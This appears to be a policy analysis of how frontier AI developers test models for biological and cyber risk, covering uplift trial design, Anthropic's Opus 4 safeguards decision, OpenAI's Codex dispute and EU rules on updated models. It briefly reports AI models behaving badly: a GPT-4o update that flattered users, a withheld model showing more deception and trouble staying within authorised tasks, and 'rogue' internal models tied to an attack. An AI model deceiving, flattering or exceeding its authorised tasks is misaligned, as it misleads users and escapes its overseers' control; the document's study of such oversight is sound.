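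Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern. This was the highest score among 13 open-weight models, all of which beat the human reference of 31%. A rule based on expert performance would therefore have flagged all 13, but a rule based on what each model adds beyond the others might have flagged none.

There is a good argument for Reflection AI's approach. Nobody can recall the weights of Kimi K3, so keeping Beam private would not have taken AI away from a would-be attacker. The relevant quantity for deciding whether to release Beam is therefore what Beam adds. But every developer can make the same argument, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Someone still has to track how much AI helps attackers in total, for example to decide how carefully companies should screen orders for synthetic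 DNA.

The argument is also weaker when the older model is closed, because its developer can restrict access to it and its safeguards may stop an attacker from using its full abilities. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a comparison with an older model if that model was safe without safeguards, or if the new model will have similar safeguards. A developer that gave its control group an older model with the safeguards removed would be comparing the new model with a version most attackers can't get.

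A control group without AI also has problems. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on participants' devices and on the network, and Zhang and colleagues had to turn off the AI answers in Google's search results. Few people now look things up without AI, and fewer will in future. The artificial setting is still useful because it gives successive trials a fixed point of comparison. A cheaper alternative would be to measure once how much uplift an older open-weight model gives over internet access alone, then use that model as the control in all later trials. Any errors in the original measurement would carry over to those trials.

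Developers could choose what to compare their models with before anyone proposed a common test method, and for now they still can. This freedom could become more useful to them if a rule fixed the test questions, because recent models easily beat the expert baselines on several biology tests. Comparing a model with its rivals would then be one of the few ways left to argue that the model needs no extra safeguards.

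### Training and pay

A rule on elicitation normally covers what testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. But in an uplift trial, the participants write the prompts, and they may do it badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Novices with AI did better than models alone on some open-ended questions, so testing the model alone would not always give the highest result.

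Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough. The researchers suggest that participants may have needed more prompting skill than the training gave them.

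A determined attacker could practise for months, so developers that want to estimate what such a person could do should train participants thoroughly, perhaps with examples from similar harmless tasks. A trial with little training instead measures how much the model helps an ordinary beginner today. Its result could soon be out of date even if the model never changes, because people are still learning how to use AI.

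Pay could affect the result too, though none of the three trials compared different rates. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour, depending on the tasks, and for most of the written work they gave no reward for correct answers. Without that reward, the control group had little reason to cheat by using AI, but both groups had less reason to keep trying. A bonus for success would make participants' motivation more like that of an attacker, who cares about the result. If it tempted some of the control group to use AI secretly, the measured uplift would be too small, so a trial that pays for success needs good monitoring.

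### An answer, a plan or a working result

Testers can mark answers quickly and objectively, but answering correctly is only a small part of making and using a weapon. Plans cover more of the steps, but experts have to guess whether they would work. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of successfully releasing the agent, while experts on terrorism and security gave them 25%. The researchers used the lower figure, although both were below their 26% threshold, which they took from the record of real plots.

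The same researchers also had to decide which improvements to count. They compared people who used the model from the start to write a plan with people who had only the internet, and they also had some people revise an earlier plan with the model's help. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Requiring both guards against false alarms, but because an attacker needs only one kind of help, it could miss a dangerous model that is very useful for starting a plan and no use for revising one.

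A working laboratory result is the most convincing outcome, but getting one is slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, during which OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The results appeared six months after the last session. A developer could hardly run such a trial on the final version of every model before release.

Counting completed steps is a reasonable compromise. Very few people finished the laboratory trial, so the step count showed progress that the main measure missed. But it could also exaggerate the danger if AI mainly helps with easy early steps and nearly everybody fails at the last ones. Developers could report both measures, provided they say beforehand which one they will use to decide whether the model needs safeguards.

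### Reporting the comparison and naming the question

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and found widespread shortcomings. They wrote a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. Basic details are often missing in other fields too. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time participants had.

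McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Developers would state how many people took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. They would also report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model. A developer without a human baseline would explain why and give another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included some of the details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

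Better reporting would help readers notice a flattering comparison, but they would still have to decide which comparison is right. More than one can be right, because the choice depends on the question. A developer deciding how well to protect a model's weights may want to know what a thief could do with them that he can't do now. A government tracking the overall threat needs a control group without AI. A company wondering whether its model could replace a missing specialist should compare it with specialists. Forcing all three to use the same control group would be a mistake.

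*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for such studies because the word specifies neither the design nor the exact quantity to estimate. A test plan should therefore state its question in full, such as "How much more often do people with one college biology course complete this task within eight weeks using the new model and the internet, compared with the internet alone?"

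The question also has to specify how to treat people who drop out. Hong and colleagues decided in advance to count them as failures in the main analysis. The benefit of AI in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance in that analysis, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The main analysis estimates the effect of offering people AI, while the narrower one is closer to the effect on those who persist, as a serious attacker presumably would.

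A developer that states the question its trial is meant to answer can still choose a convenient question. Anthropic ran its own small uplift trial for Opus 4 in 2025. That model has had several successors, and each could look harmless when compared with the model before it. A rule could therefore require one common comparison, such as novices with the internet and no AI, and let developers add others that suit the decision they face.

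## Claude Opus 4 and the reading of unclear results

A developer can run well-designed tests and still not know whether its model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic's tests had not settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out the need, so it released the model with those safeguards. A rule that fixed the test tasks and elicitation methods would still have left this decision to Anthropic.

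### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

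A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Significantly" is not defined by a number, so Anthropic ran a set of narrower tests, mostly in biology, and set a separate threshold for most of them.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
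| People planning to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Average expert (22.1%) | Above the line |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
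| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |

Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

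Anthropic had tested several checkpoints, and it gave its decision-makers the scores that any of them had achieved. This is cautious because a developer then can't leave out a high score and report only a lower one.

### A ratio just under the line

The planning trial came closest to testing what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

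The control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70.

Anthropic published no interval for these ratios and did not define the "±", but an approximate interval can be calculated for each plausible meaning. If *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two averages, the standard error of the logarithm of the Opus 4 ratio is about √((*a*/25)² + (*b*/63)²). Adding and subtracting 1.96 times this figure on the logarithmic scale gives a 95% interval.

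| If "±" means | Opus 4 (2.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, Anthropic's own threshold for acceptable risk, so the trial could not show that the model was below it. The trial also could not show that the model helped at all if the widest interval is used.

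The upper line is harder to make sense of. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached that line in this trial. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either. Ho and Berg also could not tell where the figures 2.8 and 5 came from.

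### The case for the lower level

Anthropic could have used much of the same evidence to keep Opus 4 at ASL-2. The uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, on the 33 weapons questions, and it could not design DNA that both worked and escaped screening. It beat the average expert in virology, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

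The company instead asked whether the evidence could rule out the need for ASL-3. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. An uplift of 2.53 is hard to describe as far below a line of 2.8. The agent tasks also suggested that Opus 4 was not far below the threshold, and it scored above the 80% mark on one of them.

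Anthropic was less demanding with Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. The model scored 55% and 64% on the two agent tasks, in the range where Anthropic's own criteria called for additional evaluation, but the company emphasised that it was still below 80%. Its trial result came from an earlier, probably less capable checkpoint. There was evidence in Sonnet 4's favour, including Deloitte's judgment that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7, and the decision may well have been right. But Anthropic seems to have given more weight to the absence of clear danger than it did with Opus 4.

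It was also easier for Anthropic to be cautious with Opus 4 because the safeguards were ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply them to its next and most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted practice with the safeguards before they became necessary. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would interpret an unclear result if adding stronger safeguards would delay a release by several months.

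Anthropic left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model, but in September 2025 it was still applying the stronger protections. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which Claude gave no measurable help. The pilot had only eight participants, and those without Claude also did surprisingly well, so Anthropic did not treat it as strong evidence either way.

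### Danger shown or safety shown

A simpler, invented trial shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose 10 of 30 people complete a task with a model and 5 of 30 complete it without, so the ratio of success rates is 2. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.693, with a standard error of √(1/10 − 1/30 + 1/5 − 1/30), or 0.483. The 95% interval for the logarithm runs from −0.25 to 1.64, which converts to a ratio between about 0.8 and 5.2.

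Now suppose that a ratio above 2.8 is unacceptable. Under the rule "restrict only if danger is shown", the developer can release the model without added safeguards because the interval isn't entirely above 2.8. Under the rule "restrict unless safety is shown", the developer must add safeguards because the interval isn't entirely below 2.8.

| People per group | Successes with and without the model | 95% interval for the ratio | Restrict only if danger is shown | Restrict unless safety is shown |
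|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 and 5 | 0.8 to 5.2 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 120 | 40 and 20 | 1.2 to 3.2 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 300 | 100 and 50 | 1.5 to 2.7 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

If the success rates stayed the same, the two rules would give the same result only once each group had about 240 people, roughly 25 times as many as in Anthropic's trial.

The rules also give developers opposite incentives on sample size. If a regulator has to show danger, the developer benefits from a small trial. With ten people per group, six successes against two would give a ratio of 3, over the limit, but the interval would run from about 0.8 to 11, so safeguards would not be required. A developer that has to show safety benefits from a larger trial.

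Under the stricter rule, though, a developer in this example would need about 40 people per group to avoid safeguards even if its model made no difference at all, and some harmless models would face restrictions because nobody had paid for a large enough trial. How serious this is depends on the safeguards. A classifier that occasionally blocks a biology student is a minor burden compared with the protection it gives against a pandemic, but stopping development for a year is a major burden whatever the benefit. A sensible rule might therefore require developers to show safety before they can skip safeguards that impose little burden, and require stronger evidence of danger before imposing very burdensome ones.

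### Precaution at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company classified the system as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) identifies ChatGPT agent as the company's first deployment at that level. OpenAI has since treated GPT-6 Astra the same way in biology.

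As a buffer, Google sets an alert threshold below the level at which it considers a capability critical. In its longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in late June 2025, Google said the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. In response, it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Such an alert lets a developer act on an unclear result without claiming that the model is dangerous. But Google still decides how far apart the two thresholds are and how much evidence it needs to move from one to the other.

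In biology, Google concluded that the same model was not dangerous because it did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that Google published scores from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance or explaining what would have changed its conclusion. Google's wording also means that a model that helped people past most obstacles, most of the time, would not count as dangerous.

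### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company classified as High for cyberattacks. It was also the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, and Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI classified the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

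The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of omitting some of the safeguards that this classification required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists safeguards for each threshold. For High cyber capability, these include safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting contrary to its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry sets no further condition, so the Midas Project took the High classification as enough to require them.

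OpenAI replied that it had meant these safeguards to apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The column explaining the risk, next to the safeguards, does mention a model that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" such autonomy. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version.

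The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, since a description of a risk does not normally limit when the safeguard listed beside it applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published when the framework came out, had already described cyber as the only category that triggers these safeguards. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, though, because the only reason the table gives for the safeguards involves autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), he complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

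Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its conclusion depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. It used a different burden of proof for each risk, applying safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out dangerous cyber skills, but not the full safeguards against misalignment, because it had no evidence of dangerous autonomy. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model only after the fact, and it accepted that this would not adequately protect against a misaligned model.

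The dispute is legal as well as reputational because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

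A similar argument followed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the internal model behind the attack had met its Critical cyber threshold. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs safeguards before development can continue. The head of the Midas Project thought that, on a plain reading, the model had met the threshold. Outsiders had no test results for the model, so they could make this argument only because the attack had become public.

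### How the burden of proof has changed

Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to "restrict unless safety is shown". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet the required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

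Karnofsky describes unusually directly how a strict rule can affect the choices it leaves open. If an unfavourable reading means a ruinous pause, the people who interpret the results have a strong reason to find them reassuring, however well the tests are standardised. European carmakers made more use of their discretion once fines depended on test results. Karnofsky describes only the pressure, though, so his account does not show that Anthropic's readings changed. Removing the commitment relieves that pressure, but an unfavourable reading then no longer triggers much of the response it was meant to.

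Anthropic's more recent conclusions rely heavily on comparisons with older models. Its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic later compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 similarly. Any uncertainty about the older model carries over to the new one in such a comparison.

SB 53 may also have changed which promises companies make binding. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for legal compliance just before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

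This looks more like developers moving their discretion elsewhere than most of what they have done with their test results. Once the law required companies to follow their published frameworks, they had a reason to put the stricter promises in another document. But a company may have an innocent reason, such as wanting one document that matches the headings in the law, and OpenAI's also covers the EU's Code of Practice. It is also unclear whether a court would treat the older, more detailed frameworks as outside SB 53.

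### Who makes the judgment

At Anthropic in 2025, one team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside experts supply evidence to both companies but have no vote under either procedure.

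Many other developers are less specific. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and many relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". The study graded what companies had written down, so a company with good unwritten procedures would have scored badly.

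The reasons for a decision are often harder to find than the scores. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI did not explain how it knew the models were not already past that point, although o3 matched or beat the experts on several tests. He makes the same complaint about Anthropic's clearance of Sonnet 4, and calls the thresholds in the planning trial and the 33-question test "absurd".

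Companies do have a reason to withhold some details, since a full account of where a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one. Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results private but shares the complete assessment with outside testers. This risk does not justify other omissions. Anthropic could have defined its "±", stated the highest possible score and explained how it chose 2.8 without revealing anything about pathogens. A developer could also publish which results it relied on most and which would have changed its decision.

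### Why developers resist fixed cut-offs

A fixed cut-off would remove much of this judgment, and developers resist it partly because tests saturate. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed Anthropic's cut-off on the virology questions, so by May 2025 the test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from its predecessor. If the cut-off had been binding, Anthropic would have had to put Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-3 as well. That might have been sensible, but Deloitte's graders put Sonnet 3.7's uplift at only 1.53.

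The other difficulty is that no score corresponds exactly to a level of harm. Ho and Berg argue that a low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the evidence made the danger plausible, though it didn't establish it. This suggests using easy tests to identify weak models that add little risk, but not to conclude that strong models are dangerous.

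Developers can also dispute when a cut-off applies. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49%. It may have been more honest, but we would expect a score this close to the limit if xAI had been aiming for it.

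A cut-off can also make a company less cautious if it treats a passing score as permission to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These tests examined how the model behaved rather than how much harm it could help someone do, but they required the same kind of judgment. A company that had to release or restrict models strictly by their capability scores might not have been able to hold this one back.

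Anthropic's agent tasks provide a compromise because they have a zone for further evaluation between the two lines. A standard could use the same structure and require safeguards for any model in that zone until the developer has resolved the doubt. Sonnet 4 would have started at ASL-3 under that rule. The company would no longer benefit from leaving the question open, though it could still choose which further tests to run unless it had to file its decision rules in advance.

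## When an updated model counts as the same model under European rules

Test results apply only to the model as it was when tested. After release, developers keep training a model, connect it to new tools and let it use more computing power for each answer, often without changing its name. Nobody could fully reassess a model after every small change, but a developer that never had to reassess could release a harmless version and gradually make it dangerous.

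The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep assessing models with "systemic risk", which mostly means those above its compute threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The Code sets a standard for the testing but does not prescribe the tasks. Evaluations must be state of the art and must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could.

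### The assessment cycle

A company that signs the Code must fully assess a model before first putting it on the EU market. It identifies the risks, which always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and large-scale manipulation. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by applying criteria it has written itself and allowing a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

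Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points". The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, compute used per answer or access to tools. The company chooses the points and justifies them in its safety framework. It also monitors the model after release and tracks serious incidents. If the tests, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, the company has to test more thoroughly or start a new full assessment.

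A company must update the Model Report, and repeat the full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident and the discovery that earlier tests were misleading. If the company caused the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that still hold.

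The Code doesn't define "materially", so the company decides whether an update meets that standard. But it must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. That last exception doesn't include the word "materially", so a series of small updates should still lead to a new assessment within six months. Less capable models have no such deadline. Cyber abilities are also improving fast enough that six months is a long time.

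### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Some duties no longer apply if a company can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison resembles the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment, but the company makes it separately for each risk. A model could therefore qualify for biological risks but not for cyberattacks.

The company must normally have completed the full assessment of the reference model, judged its risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. Models that were on the market before the Code was published are exempt from these requirements. This includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025 without a system card. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Older models will matter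 less as newer ones become more capable, but a small model released in 2026 could still score below a large one from early 2025.

To show that a new model is similar to the reference model, the company must meet three conditions. First, it must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. It must also allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty.

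| Duty | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Not required for the exempt risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for the exempt risk |
| Updated report every six months | Not required if the model is exempt for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Public summary of the safety framework | Not required if all the company's models are exempt |

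The wording on the public summary of the Model Report leaves unclear whether a model must be exempt for every risk or only for one, though requiring it for every risk would fit the Code's purpose better. The company must still run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and explain the comparison to the AI Office, but the public may not see any of that explanation.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because it proves more dangerous than expected, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped. The newer model can presumably stay on the market in the meantime.

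### A family of three models

Suppose a company develops three models, called Large, Medium and Small, and later fine-tunes Medium on computer security code. The benchmark scores below are invented.

| Version | Biology | Cyber | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 55 | Whether an older model could serve as its reference |
| Small | 38 | 35 | Which benchmarks are relevant |
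| Medium | 51 | 56 | Whether a score one point above Large's is close enough |
| Medium after fine-tuning | 51 | 58 | Whether the change is material, and which version to compare it with |

The company first has to decide whether it has three models or one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds general abilities. If the same developer changes the model after that, the result still counts as the same model, whatever the company calls it. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

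If each size had its own pre-training run, the company has three models. If it made the smaller two by compressing Large, they are probably versions of Large. Distillation is harder to classify, because a student model can learn from a teacher and still have its own large training run. Under the guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher, although the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge had described the opposite rule. A small enough student could therefore fall outside the systemic-risk rules if it counts as a new model, but not if it counts as a version of Large.

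If they are three models and Large beats every older model, Large gets a full assessment with outside evaluators. Small then qualifies for the exemption easily. Medium qualifies for biology, but its cyber score is one point above Large's. The Code's two instructions about error conflict somewhat in this case. A noisy benchmark makes it easier to call one point negligible, but it also means the safety margin should be wider. A cautious company would bring in outside evaluators for Medium's cyber abilities, though a less cautious one could defend not doing so.

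The fine-tuned version is legally still Medium. The company can release it without a new assessment if it considers the change immaterial. Otherwise it must reassess before release, but could still seek the exemption. The new version scores 3 points above Large but only 2 above the original Medium, so the company would prefer the original as the reference, and nothing in the Code clearly prevents this. An exempt model still goes through the full assessment process, with some parts reduced, and can then apparently serve as a reference itself. Each version could stay close to its predecessor while the scores rose from 55 to 56, 58 and beyond. The safety margin and the ban on ignoring other grounds for concern should eventually stop this, but the company itself applies both.

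### Rules based on compute, wording and time

The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this threshold does not apply to the original developer. The threshold is deliberately high. Many European businesses adapt existing models, and a Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that small modifications should not trigger all the obligations. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach a third.

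If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold for a modification is 10^25. A firm that fine-tunes the model to stop refusing dangerous requests might use 3 × 10^21, or 0.01% of the original compute, and could make the model much more useful to an attacker. Connecting the model to a debugger or the internet takes no training compute at all. Four firms could also modify the model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. Together they would use more compute than the original training, but none would cross the threshold alone. The guidelines don't say whether to add such modifications together. They do say that what matters is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, and that compute is only an indication of this. The Commission could still act against a dangerous modification that used little compute, though a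 firm could not easily predict when.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law does not define that term or set a numerical threshold for it. The developer's safety framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the criterion is public, and the developer must follow it. But a precise criterion exposes a developer to penalties more than a vague one does, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

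Developers' own policies once had firmer triggers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also accounts for more efficient training methods, and at least every three months. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase, and Google's first framework, from 2024, used a sixfold one. The spread suggests that nobody had a strong reason for any particular multiple.

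In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rule to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. It counted the six months by the calendar because it had no good way to measure such improvements. The compute threshold covered a sudden expansion of training before six months were up, and the time limit covered fine-tuning that used too little compute to reach that threshold. Neither would require an assessment in time if an improvement that used little compute made a model dangerous within a week. The policy that replaced this one in February 2026 relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months, with a further discussion when Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable".

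### The GPT-4o update

Most of these triggers would miss a change like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model, which kept the same name, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that it had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update without announcing it in advance because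 it expected the change to be subtle.

A compute multiple would almost certainly not have caught this update, and the third-of-compute guideline doesn't apply to a developer's changes to its own model. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to recognise that an update it considered subtle was a substantial modification. The Code, which didn't exist yet, is better in theory because it covers changes in a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. But it too depends on what the company has grounds to believe, and OpenAI's measurements were reassuring.

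The episode shows that a company can markedly change a model's behaviour without intending to, under an unchanged name, and learn of it from users. Flattery is very different from help with a biological weapon, so the episode doesn't show that an ordinary update can make a model dangerous in that sense.

### Triggers that add up small changes

A measured-change trigger depends on how much a model's test results have changed, rather than on compute or time. A cumulative trigger compares each update with the last fully assessed version, as annawang proposed for waiting periods.

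Suppose a developer must do a full assessment whenever an update scores at least 4 points above the comparison version. It releases an update every month, and each raises the model's true score by 1 point. The measured difference between two versions varies randomly around the true difference, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Months since the full assessment | True gain since then | Chance of a trigger that month, compared with the previous version | Chance of a trigger that month, compared with the last assessed version |
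|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 3 points | 7% | 31% |
| 6 | 6 points | 7% | 84% |
| 12 | 12 points | 7% | over 99% |

The first comparison detects gradual improvement only by chance. If a rule led developers to split large updates into small ones, that would be displaced latitude, but there is no public evidence so far that this has happened. Developers released frequent small updates long before the Code, and they have good commercial reasons to do so.

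Cumulative triggers have drawbacks too. The developer has to keep the last assessed version and rerun it whenever the benchmarks or scaffold change, or the scores won't be comparable. Noise in the scores also causes false alarms. With ten benchmarks like the one above and independent errors, a model that had not improved would set off at least one trigger in about one month in five. The developer could reduce false alarms by repeating any test that gives a surprising result before starting a full assessment.

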